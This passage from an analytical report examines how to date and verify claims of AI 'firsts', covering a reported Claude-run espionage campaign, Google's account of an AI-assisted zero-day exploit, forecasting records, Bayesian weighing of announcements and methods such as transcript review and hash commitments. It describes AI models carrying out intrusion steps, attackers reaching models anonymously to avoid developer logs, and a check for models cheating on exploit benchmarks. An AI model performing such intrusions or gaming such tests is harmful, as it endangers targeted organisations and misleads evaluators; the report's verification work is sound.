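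Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found the use of Claude odd, because a state-backed Chinese group could have used a private model and using Claude made detection likely. She suggested that the hackers wanted Washington to notice. Other hackers may also be using private models, where Anthropic cannot see them. Who ran the campaign matters less for dating the capability than what Claude did. Klein's public evidence for a Chinese link includes overlaps with earlier groups' infrastructure, the choice of targets, activity during office hours and a pause on a Chinese holiday. China's foreign ministry said that the country does not support hacking.

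One reason to believe the report is that Anthropic had the logs, which are the most direct evidence of AI use that an investigator can have. Only Anthropic held them. The company also disclosed unflattering facts, including the misuse of its own product, the invented results and the low number of successes. A report meant purely as advertising would probably have left out the last two.

On 8 October 2025, the security firm Volexity reported with high confidence that another group with suspected links to China used AI in its operations. Volexity had no access to the group's AI accounts, so it inferred the use of AI from nonsensical decisions and from the pace and variety of the attacks. It wrote that no single piece of evidence can prove such use. As The Stack points out, Volexity published indicators of compromise. Readers could use these to check whether the group had attacked them, but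 not whether it had used AI. Anthropic had direct evidence of AI use in the attack it reported, but published nothing that would let victims recognise the attack.

On balance, Anthropic's report is good evidence that by September 2025 an AI model could carry out many steps of a real intrusion within a framework that people built and supervised. Klein said the campaign was not fully automatic. The 80 to 90% figure is best treated as a rough estimate of Claude's share of the steps that Anthropic could see.

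### Google's zero-day report

Google had less direct evidence for the next reported first use. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, describes criminals who planned to attack many organisations through a zero-day in a popular system administration tool. The flaw let anyone with a valid username and password skip the second login check. Google said it had "high confidence" that the criminals had used an AI model to help discover the flaw and turn it into an exploit. It called this the first such case it had identified.

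Elsewhere in the report, Google quotes prompts that state-backed hackers sent to its AI model, Gemini. It had no such record in this case because it did not believe the criminals had used Gemini. Its published evidence about authorship came from the script itself. The code contained a great many explanatory comments, like those in teaching material, and had a tidy layout typical of the text that AI models learn from. It also contained an invented severity score. Security specialists rate flaws on a standard scale, usually when they publish them, so a secret flaw would not normally have a score. A criminal has little reason to make one up, but a model trained on thousands of public reports on flaws might add one because such reports usually include one.

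Bayes' rule shows how much such signs are worth:

odds after seeing the signs = odds before × (chance of the signs if AI did it / chance of the signs if AI did not)

If 60% of exploit scripts written by AI showed these signs and only 2% of those written by people did, the signs would multiply the odds that AI wrote the script by 30. A reader who started at even odds should then be about 97% sure that it did. Nobody has measured these rates for criminals' code, but an invented score together with the other signs could plausibly be evidence this strong.

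If a person found the flaw and then asked a model to write the script, the comments, layout and invented score would look the same as if AI had done both. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the style of the code doesn't change the odds that AI found the flaw. Many programmers now have AI write their code, and criminals who find flaws by hand have good reason to do the same.

Google's argument that AI helped to find the flaw is based on the type of flaw. The tool's developer had written an exception into the login code that contradicted its own security rule. Conventional scanners look mainly for crashes and unsafe handling of data, so they tend to miss such contradictions, but AI models and people can spot them by reading the code and working out what the developer intended. If such flaws make up 60% of the ones that criminals find with AI and 30% of the ones they find without it, a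 reader who starts at 50% should become 67% sure that AI helped to find this one. Combined with the 97% for writing, that gives about a 65% chance that AI did both. These figures are invented, but no plausible ones would make the published evidence for discovery as strong as the evidence for writing.

Google may have better evidence. *Google Says Criminal Hackers Used A.I. to Find a Major Software Flaw* (Volz, 2026), in The New York Times, reports that John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said the company had other indicators that AI had written the code but declined to discuss them. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, reviewed the findings before publication and called them "the closest thing yet to a fingerprint at the crime scene" (Quartz, 2026). Joyce's opinion carries weight, but it is about whether AI wrote the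 script, and he also warned that it can be hard to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a piece of code.

Outsiders could check very little because Google did not name the software, the criminals or the AI model, or say exactly when the attack took place. The report's wording also varies. The Times quotes it as saying the criminals "likely leveraged" a model, but the text on Google's website omits "likely".

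It is also unclear whether anyone used the exploit successfully. In its summary, Google refers to a criminal "using" the exploit, then says that Google's discovery may have prevented its use. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), errors in the criminals' implementation probably also interfered. That article calls this the first confirmed case of its kind, but the evidence better supports the wording in Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026), which says it "may be the first known case".

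Style will also become a weaker clue over time. An attacker can delete the comments or ask the model not to write any, and as more people program with AI, fewer scripts will be written without it. An investigator who relies on style will mostly catch careless attackers and may credit AI with discoveries that people made.

### A drone in Libya and a withdrawn paper

Military reporting produced a similar confusion five years earlier. In March 2021, the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya reported that in 2020, forces allied with the Libyan government had pursued retreating fighters with drones and other weapons, including the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. The panel described the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon, programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. In May 2021, news outlets ran headlines saying that a drone might have killed people on its own for the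 first time.

The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do and said it was present in the fighting, but did not say that one had chosen a human target in that battle or killed anybody. The manufacturer, STM, said the drone attacks only after an operator gives the command, although it had an obvious interest in saying so. Wreckage can identify a drone without showing whether a person selected its target. The report is therefore weak evidence for a first autonomous killing in 2020, but it does not rule one out.

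A more recent mistake was about how often attackers use AI. In a 2025 working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, researchers from the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security analysed more than 2,800 ransomware incidents and attributed about 80% of them to groups that use AI. Beaumont objected that the paper named almost every major ransomware group as an AI user without evidence. MIT took the paper down that autumn.

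The method would have exaggerated the share of attacks that used AI even with a sound list of groups. It counts every attack by a listed group, even if the group uses AI only to translate its ransom notes or in one attack out of ten. People who then describe 80% of attacks as "AI-powered" are mistaking attacks by groups that use AI for attacks that used AI. Both this paper and the Kargu-2 headlines rest on the assumption that an attacker who had a capability had used it.

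### The autumn of 2026

By late 2026 there were far more reports of attacks with AI, and investigators were describing systems that acted more independently. On 16 November, Google announced what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). A year earlier, Anthropic had also announced a first, but for an attack that AI had "largely" carried out, so the two claims do not conflict. Google also found state-backed groups and criminals adopting systems in which several AI agents work together (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*).

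*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which someone stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

The database grades 146 of the 289 cases as confirmed, which requires evidence such as a developer's logs, recovered prompts or malware that contacts a model. Another 110 are inferred from traces such as the style of the code, and 33 are only suspected. Only 57 cases, about one in five, were reported by two or more independent publishers. The compilers warn that they are counting published reports. Part of the increase could therefore come from investigators looking harder for AI, or from companies finding such cases more newsworthy.

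Attacks can become more common without new techniques. In 2025 SecurityWeek quoted Steve Povolny, a research director at the security firm Exabeam, as saying that attackers' methods had not changed much but had become far easier, faster and cheaper to use. That fits Beaumont's point that the techniques in Anthropic's report were familiar. Familiar techniques can still be a serious problem, because attackers can now try every organisation, including those that neglect their updates and might once have escaped attention.

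Forecasters can use the yearly totals to date when reports of AI-assisted attacks became common, but the models involved may have been able to do this work earlier.

### Why "first reported" means "no later than"

If investigators are right about what the AI did in a real attack, then

date of the ability ≤ first use ≤ first detected use ≤ first report

where ≤ means "no later than". Each gap can be long, and the size of the middle one depends on how often investigators recognise AI when attackers use it. If they recognise it in a share q of attacks, and the attacks are independent, the average number that go unrecognised before the first discovery is

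(1 − q) / q

If q is 2%, an average of 49 attacks happen before the one announced as the first. At five attacks a month, that is almost ten months of attacks. Hultquist made a similar point about Google's discovery, telling Axios that for every zero-day his team can trace to AI "there are probably many more out there".

Attackers who run an open model on their own computers are the least likely to be detected, because no developer has a log of what they did. Others get anonymous access to closed models through intermediaries, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group, so the developer may have a log that doesn't identify the customer. The first cases discovered are also likely to be the clumsy ones. Otto reports that the automated tools in Google's November case sacrificed stealth for speed and left plenty of traces. A careful group could have used AI earlier, for a narrower purpose,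 and left nothing an investigator would recognise.

The formula works only if the claim is true and the dates refer to the same ability. If a person found the flaw in Google's case, 11 May 2026 is not the latest possible date for criminals first using AI to discover zero-days, though it may still be the latest for their first using AI to write exploits for them. The campaign Anthropic reported gives September 2025 as the latest possible date for the first AI intrusions under human supervision, but gives no date for unsupervised ones. If a claim is true, new evidence can only move the date of first use earlier. An old file in an archive did that for AI-enabled malware, and a developer might do the same for intrusions by searching its logs from 2024.

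## Forecasting records and how to discount a claim

Researchers took almost two years to find MalTerminal and correct the date of the first malware that writes its own code with AI. Forecasters have to decide how far to believe a claim when it appears, and they start from what they already expected. Two studies by one research institute suggest that such expectations have underestimated the speed of some developments and overestimated that of others.

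### Two surveys about biology

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. Respondents estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a higher bar than matching the average expert. The median respondent expected this only after 2030, according to the abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Tests run with SecureBio then showed that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

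The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. An official who trusted the mistaken forecast date would have planned with the lower figure until after 2030, even though AI already matched the virologists. The higher figure isn't necessarily right either, because an expert who learns that AI passed the test so early might conclude that the test is a weaker sign of danger than it had seemed.

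In the second study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of Active Site's laboratory trial with novices: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

| Median forecast of success on all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
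|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, as forecast, four or fewer successes among 77 people would occur about once in a million trials, so chance is very unlikely to explain the forecast's error. The 12% forecast for the internet group is less clearly wrong, because if it were correct, a result as low as the actual one would occur 9% of the time.

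More than half of the error came from overestimating how many novices would succeed at the laboratory work with the internet alone. If respondents had known that this figure would be 6.6%, and had still expected AI to multiply it by 2.3, they would have predicted about 15% success with AI, which removes 12 of the 22 percentage points of error. The trial also cannot firmly rule out a ratio of 2.3, because only nine people in the two groups completed all three tasks. The survey is therefore good evidence that forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed, but weaker evidence that they overestimated AI's contribution.

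The two studies are consistent because a test score depends almost entirely on the model, and developers release better models several times a year. Success in a laboratory also depends on the user's skill, time and physical work that the model does not do. Someone who treats a high score as proof of practical ability will expect the effects too early, even if the score itself came sooner than they expected. The o3 result was already public when the second survey began and may have led some respondents to raise their forecasts.

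Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the result. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 people did not change their estimates. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models. Half of the forecasts were between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one participant in a group of 77. The respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

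### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

A wider set of predictions mostly underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (over 1,000 AI researchers, median) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
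| Best score on FrontierMath (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

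Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would take six months took six to 18 months.

The last two rows show that practical effects do not always come late. Customers bought AI services faster than forecasters expected, although most forecasters correctly predicted little effect on employment or national output by now. A company can subscribe to an AI service with one decision, but many other things have to change before national output grows noticeably. The number of steps between a model's ability and an event may matter more than whether the event is "practical".

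Todd's scoring covers a single period of fast progress. Most of his measures also track the same improvement in the same few models, so five misses in one direction are weaker evidence than five unrelated misses would be.

People who followed AI closely did better at predicting test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines predictions for the end of 2025 by 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter and its social media posts. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They predicted a score of 1.1 on a set of machine-learning research problems, and the actual score was 1.13. They slightly overestimated the score on one software benchmark and greatly underestimated the score on Cybench, a set of professional hacking exercises. They expected 62% on Cybench, but the best model scored 82%. Epoch AI attributes that error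 partly to people who called the benchmark hard without extrapolating from the existing trend in scores.

Superforecasters have a mixed record. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that AI later reached on three benchmarks, while subject experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. But superforecasters came closest on the laboratory trial. A habit of expecting little change could explain both results, because it leads to bad forecasts when progress is fast and good ones when an intervention has no clear effect.

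### How wording decides the outcome

Whether a forecast counts as correct also depends on the question's wording. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 but left open whether the model needed them. The announcement led to conflicting outcomes on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions that other users write.

The Manifold market *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* left its resolution to its author's best judgement. It resolved Yes on 23 May, the day after Anthropic's announcement. Some traders objected that Anthropic had adopted safeguards without finding that the model had crossed the threshold. Another user replied that a model counts as ASL-3 if it needs the precautions.

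Manifold's question *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* required a statement "without hedging". Its author planned to resolve it Yes, but decided to wait after another user pointed out Anthropic's caveat. Traders put the chance of a Yes at 89% while the question remained open. Two bets based on the same beliefs about Opus 4 could therefore have different results, with one already won and the other still unresolved.

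Two other Manifold questions counted different dates. *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3* used the date when the model finished training, and its author waited six months in case an older model turned out to qualify. *When will there first be a credible report* used the date of the first credible public evidence. A model that finished training in March and appeared in May would fall in a different quarter under each question. The first question's date is closer to the one that matters for safety, but the question resolved to "Other" in November 2025 because its listed quarters stopped at the beginning of that year.

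Questions tied to a company's policy can also become unanswerable when the company changes the policy. The 421 forecasters predicted whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, so that question had no result. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to High, and it did. Epoch AI concludes that they underestimated how much AI could help non-experts. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since OpenAI first applied the High rating to ChatGPT agent as a precaution. The forecasters may have judged the models correctly and misjudged how cautious OpenAI would be.

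Current forecasting questions still have this problem. Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it had met its own capability threshold for AI research and development, based on expected progress and overall acceleration. According to the forecasting firm FutureSearch, this does not by itself resolve a question about whether Anthropic will declare by May 2027 that a model needs its next level of safeguards, because the filing does not name a model. A newspaper could reasonably call the filing a first even though that question remains open.

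RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) set a loose condition for AI's role and a strict one for disruption. It covered attacks on critical infrastructure in the G20 countries before 1 July 2026. Credible reports that called an attack "AI-enabled" were enough to establish AI's role, even if AI had only written the phishing emails. But the attack also had to disrupt operations, for example by stopping a service for at least two hours. Pure espionage did not count, so a campaign identical to the one in Anthropic's espionage report, which the background text cited, would not have qualified. The question resolved No, and the 67 forecasters' final probability was 4%.

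They were right about the question they had. But a state may be able to carry out such an attack with AI and prefer to steal secrets quietly, so the No isn't evidence that no state has the ability. A similar question covered 2024. According to the copy in Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*, a Yes required an AI-assisted attack that killed someone, caused $10 million in damage or stopped a major organisation from functioning. That question also resolved No, although MalTerminal probably already existed.

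Jacob Pfau, a researcher at AISI, estimates that fewer than 5% of questions on the betting site Polymarket have contentious resolutions, and considers AI questions on Manifold and Metaculus much worse. *Long list of AI questions* suggests a "resolution council" to decide cases that a question's wording cannot settle. A council could decide what "first" should mean, but it would still depend on the evidence companies and investigators had published.

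### From a trend to a starting probability

Before weighing a claim, a forecaster should write down exactly what it asserts, including the success rate and the amount of human help, and then estimate how likely that was before the announcement. The trend in earlier results is the natural place to start. If errors around the trend follow a bell curve, then

starting probability = Φ[(announcement date − date the trend predicts) / typical error]

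Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value, and the typical error is one standard deviation. If the trend predicts the ability four months after the announcement, with a typical error of eight months, the claim starts with a probability of Φ(−0.5), or about 31%. An announcement a little ahead of the trend is therefore quite believable before anyone looks at the evidence for it. With the same typical error, an announcement two years ahead would start at about 0.1%.

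Forecasters need to adjust test scores before extending their trend, because when progress is steady, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Todd admits to overlooking this. Forecasters can make the adjustment by converting scores to log odds, which METR also uses when it fits success rates against task length. On that scale, the 421 forecasters expected Cybench scores to rise by 1.1 during 2025, but scores rose by 2.1. Their error of 20 percentage points therefore means they predicted about half of the actual progress.

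The typical error also depends on the records above. It may be a few months for a benchmark with a long series of results. A practical effect that nobody has measured before, such as novices' success in a laboratory, may have no trend, and any starting probability for it should stay well away from 0 and 100%.

### Weighing the report

Bayes' rule, used to calculate the odds that AI wrote the criminals' exploit script, also applies to announcements. To get the odds that a claim is true, the reader multiplies the odds before the announcement by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of such an announcement if the claim is true divided by its chance if the claim is false.

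All the probabilities in this example are invented. A developer announces that its model can carry out a complete break-in without human help. Based on the trend, the claim has a 30% chance of being true. The developer would publish a report like this one 60% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false, perhaps because it overlooked a hint in the scaffold or chose an easy target. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3. An outside tester then repeats the result on its own targets, which would happen 80% of the time if the claim is true and 8% if it is false, a ratio of 10.

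| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend alone | | 0.43 | 30% |
| Developer's report | 3 | 1.29 | 56% |
| Independent repetition | 10 | 12.9 | 93% |

From the developer's report alone, a sceptical reader would put the odds that the claim is true at slightly better than even. Most of the reader's confidence comes from an outsider repeating the test, because someone who chooses different targets is unlikely to make the developer's mistakes.

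A failed repetition is also evidence. If the outside tester had failed, the ratio would have been 20/92, and the probability would have dropped from 56% to 22%. The size of the drop depends on how hard the tester tried. Suppose a tester with a small token budget would succeed only 30% of the time if the claim is true and 3% if it is false. Success would still have a ratio of 10, but failure would lower the probability only to 48%. This is why Semgrep's failures with whole files were such weak evidence about what Opus 4.6 could do.

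Precautionary declarations should get a low likelihood ratio. If a developer would say "we cannot rule it out" 90% of the time when a model is over the threshold and 60% of the time when it is somewhat below, the ratio is 1.5. The statement then raises a 30% starting probability that the model is over the threshold to only 39%.

These figures concern only whether the model has the ability, not whether it was the first to have it. If a reader is 93% sure the model has the ability but thinks there is a 40% chance that an earlier or unreleased model also had it, the probability that the claim of being first is true is 0.93 × 0.60, or 56%.

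### Correcting the date

Once a claim looks likely to be true, the forecaster should subtract the estimated testing and disclosure delays from its date. Suppose a developer announced an ability on 1 October. Known gaps between an event and its publication run from ten days to about seven months, so two months is a reasonable estimate for the disclosure delay, with a range of one to four. If the estimate for the testing delay is three months, with a range of zero to eight, the ability most likely dates from about May and could date back to the previous October.

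Other evidence can narrow that range. If the developer tested an earlier checkpoint on the same task in March, with the same scaffold and a generous budget, and it failed many times, the capability is very unlikely to have first appeared the previous October. For a real attack, the forecaster must also subtract the time that passed before anyone detected it.

Forecasters should make this correction only once, at the end. Most trend lines use model release dates, so they already include typical delays. The starting probability compares the announcement date with that line, so both dates are public. Moving the announcement back five months before that comparison would make the claim look five months earlier relative to the trend, and so more surprising than it is. If a question resolves on the first public report, as one of the Manifold questions does, the date needs no correction.

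### Why many claimants produce false firsts

Dozens of companies, security firms and research groups now look for firsts, and each has some chance of being wrong. If n of them independently examine an ability that doesn't exist yet, and each has a chance e of wrongly announcing it, then

chance of at least one false first = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If 20 reporters each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly claiming that a capability has first appeared, the chance of at least one false claim is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Even a careful community will therefore probably produce a false first. Cutting each reporter's error chance to 1% lowers the figure to 18%.

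One group's mistaken announcement makes the news, while the other 19 groups have nothing to announce. Suppose each group would report the ability 60% of the time if it is real and 5% of the time if it isn't. A report from one group that the reader had picked in advance would then have a likelihood ratio of 60/5, or 12, and would raise a 30% starting probability to 84%. News that *any* of the 20 groups has reported the ability has a ratio of only about 1.6, because such news is nearly certain if the ability is real and 64% likely if it isn't. It would raise the same starting probability to 40%.

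The other groups' failure to report the ability is also evidence against the claim. If the ability were real and all 20 groups had tested for it, about 12 should have found it. A claim becomes steadily less likely to be true as months pass without a second report, provided many others have the same model and a reason to look. The argument is weaker when outsiders lack access to the model, as most did with Mythos Preview in April 2026.

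### Claims that share one source

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each report adds evidence of its own. The OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry titled *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), which classes the campaign as harm that has occurred and collects articles from outlets including Axios and The Financial Express. The articles relay Anthropic's report, so a reader who gave two of them a ratio of 3 each would be counting the same evidence twice. That would raise a 30% probability that the claim is true to 79%, when the evidence justifies only 56%.

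Once a first article has appeared, the correct ratio for a second is the chance that it would appear if the claim is true, divided by the chance that it would appear if the claim is false. Newspapers cover a striking announcement either way, so the ratio is close to 1. It is higher if a journalist obtained something new, such as confirmation from a victim.

Shared sources are sometimes harder to spot. Two security firms may test a model with the same borrowed scaffold, so that both tests include the same hint. A forecaster may fit a trend to data that already includes the new model's score, then count the announcement of that score as new evidence. Forecasting questions can also spread a claim. The RAND question included Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90%, so everyone who made a prediction was shown it.

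### Trends that break

A starting probability taken from a trend is misleading if the trend has changed. In early 2025, Todd could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the slow trend and the fast one. The fast trend continued, and those forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. Taking the midpoint can also produce a date that neither trend supports, such as late July when one trend predicts an ability in March and the other predicts it in December.

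It is better to keep both trends and give each a weight. Suppose the old trend gives a claim a 10% chance, a faster one would give it 70%, and the forecaster puts a 25% weight on the faster one. The starting probability is

0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 70% = 25%

A report with a ratio of 3 raises this to 50%. Someone who considered only the old trend would have reached only 25% and might have dismissed a true claim. With the 60% and 20% chances from the earlier example, the same report also raises the weight on the faster trend from 25% to 40%, so the next surprising claim should start from a higher probability.

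This does not protect against a change that nobody has imagined. In the survey of AI researchers, half of the answers predicted that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics in 2054 or later, but AI solved one less than two years after the survey. A forecaster who had given very fast progress almost no probability would have needed overwhelming evidence to believe the first report of that solution.

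### Denials

A claim that AI cannot do something should be discounted in the same way as a claim that it can. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted AI's progress on open mathematical problems. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of such problems. Marcus's confidence was not evidence, because a critic who expects little from AI would have said the same whether or not AI was about to gain the ability.

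A null result from a careful experiment is stronger evidence, but often weaker than readers suppose. Active Site's trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A non-significant result would therefore occur 64% of the time if AI really doubled the odds, and 95% of the time if it had no effect. The ratio is about 1.5 in favour of no effect, so a reader who began with even odds between the two would move to a 60% probability of no effect. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so for that comparison the ratio is 3.5 and the reader would move to 78%. The actual result was somewhat stronger evidence than this, because the group with AI did slightly worse than the other, but the forecasters who barely changed their estimates of outbreak risk were not unreasonable.

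Claims that a capability has not yet appeared also need their dates corrected. A forecaster should record the Active Site result as "no large effect found by August 2025" and rely on the trend for the months since.

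## How outsiders can verify a claim, and what governments can do meanwhile

In the earlier worked example, a developer's report raised the probability that a hacking claim was true from 30% to 56%, and an outside tester's success raised it to 93%. Outsiders can supply this stronger evidence in several ways, but most require the developer's cooperation.

### Access before release

Only the developer can let an outsider run an unreleased model. The developer also chooses which version the outsider gets, for how long, and often what the outsider may publish. If that version still refuses hacking requests, the test measures its safeguards as well as its hacking ability. If training continues afterward, the released model may be stronger than the one tested.

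A short access period limits the number of attempts a tester can make. Suppose a tester has five days, each attempt takes ten hours, and the developer allows five attempts at once. That makes 60 attempts, or three for each of 20 tasks. A model that completes a task 20% of the time would fail all three attempts about half the time, and the tester might record an ability as missing when it was only unreliable.

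The best outside testers have private tests and a long record of results. AISI has tracked AI hacking abilities since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with older models on targets that Anthropic had not chosen. A success under those conditions shows that the tested version had the ability by the test date, but not how long the model had had it or whether another company's unreleased model had it first.

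### Retesting older models

A tester can also give an older model today's scaffold, prompts and token budget. Suppose a rival of Aldermoor's released a model in November 2025, and in July 2026 a tester gives it the same setup as Larkspur. If it completes the mail-server task in seven of 20 attempts, the ability existed by November 2025, and Larkspur was not the first model to have it. A failure would prove much less, because the older model might still succeed with next year's methods.

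Comparisons between older and newer models are misleading if the newer model's training data included the answers. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in Linux, it sometimes referred to published instructions for doing so. An older model trained before those instructions appeared would do worse for that reason alone, making the ability look newer than it is.

Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by testing models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. They used 12 real attacks reported after 1 January 2026, later than any tested model's training data. With eight attempts per contract, Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12. It took $35 million in simulated money, about 75% more than the next best model, so older models already had much of the ability.

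On ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome's web engine, every model could trigger the flaws. Among the Claude models, only Opus 4.6 and its successors made any progress towards a working exploit. This dates the first partial ability in Claude models to February 2026, at least within the benchmark's limit of 300 turns. Outsiders can retest a closed model only while its developer keeps it available, so withdrawing old models also removes evidence of when a capability first appeared.

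### Reading the transcripts

When the developer runs a test itself, outsiders can still check the record. For ExploitBench, Anthropic gave the benchmark's creators the results and every transcript to check. Software had already scored each attempt on 16 abilities. For the harder ones, it repeated the attack with the computer's memory arranged differently, so a model could not pass by copying in an address that happened to work once. Another program searched the transcripts for signs of cheating.

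A transcript can reveal a hint in the prompt, a person's intervention or a shortcut, but not runs that the developer left out. ExploitBench limits that problem by fixing the number of trials at three per test version, so a missing run would leave a gap.

Reviewers also need to know what counted as a success. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview had about ten times as many successes as Opus 4.6 when only the intended flaw counted. When breaking in through any other flaw also counted, Mythos Preview had 226 successes and Opus 4.6 had 36, a ratio of about six. The broader count is a better guide to danger because an attacker would not care which flaw worked. The narrower count is more useful for measuring whether a model can exploit a particular flaw it has been given.

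### Reporting standards

Most readers will never see a transcript, so they depend on the developer's report. STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues drew up in consultation with 23 experts, sets out six groups of requirements for reports on chemical and biological tests.

| The report should state | An outsider can then judge |
|---|---|
| The ability, the threat it relates to, and the score that would cause concern | Whether the test fits the claim |
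| The number and format of the questions, an example, and the grading method | How hard the test is |
| The version tested, its safeguards, and the elicitation | Whether a low score reflects a weak effort |
| Typical scores, the number of runs, and the uncertainty | Whether chance could explain the result |
| Who the human experts or novices were, and how they did | What "better than experts" means |
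| The conclusion, what would change it, and how long staff had to interpret the results | Whether the decision follows from the evidence |

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed (2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of that spring. Each report contained useful details the others lacked, but all three were weak on examples of test material and on the exact elicitation conditions. The elicitation conditions matter most for dating a capability's first appearance, because nobody can repeat the test on an older model without them.

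If some test questions are too dangerous to publish, a developer can show them privately to a government institute and publish the rest of the report. The paper also argues that a wider pool of experts should see the details, since developers sometimes test models under severe time pressure. A complete report is easier to check, but the developer still supplies all the information in it.

### Sealed evidence

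A developer can prove that it had a document on a certain date without showing the document to anyone. The method is a hash commitment. Aldermoor could have used one as follows:

1. On 15 March it saves its report on Larkspur as a file and runs the file through SHA-3, a public mathematical function that turns a file of any length into a short code.
2. It publishes the code the same day and keeps the file secret.
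3. The mail server's maintainers repair the flaw.
4. On 2 June Aldermoor publishes the file. Anyone can run SHA-3 on it and compare the result with the code from March.

If the codes match, the file existed by 15 March. The public would still learn of the ability in June, but would know that Aldermoor had recorded it at least 79 days earlier.

The method depends on two properties of SHA-3. First, nobody can work backwards from the code to the file, so attackers learn nothing from the code. A short, guessable file needs random text added, because an outsider could otherwise try likely sentences until one matched. Second, nobody can make another file with the same code and swap it in later. Anthropic used 224-bit codes, and finding any two files that share one would take about 2¹¹² attempts. A machine making a billion billion attempts per second would need around 160 million years.

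Carlini and colleagues published 15 such codes with their article on Mythos Preview in April 2026. The files behind the codes covered attacks on web browsers, a bypass for a phone's lock screen, weaknesses in cryptography software and other flaws, many of them still unfixed. Anthropic promised to replace each code with its file within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software.

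On 17 July, all 15 codes in the article were still unopened, but none was necessarily late. The deadline for a flaw reported on the day of the announcement was 20 August. If a code still has no document after that date, Anthropic either reported the flaw after the day of the announcement or missed its deadline.

Anthropic has opened other commitments. In May it started a public ledger of flaws that its models had found in open-source software, each with a new, longer code. It opened one entry on 2 June, about a flaw in how the Botan cryptography library checks certificates, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan* (2026). This is probably the flaw behind one of the April codes. But the ledger uses a different file with its own code, so publishing that file does not open the April commitment.

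### When the date on a commitment is wrong

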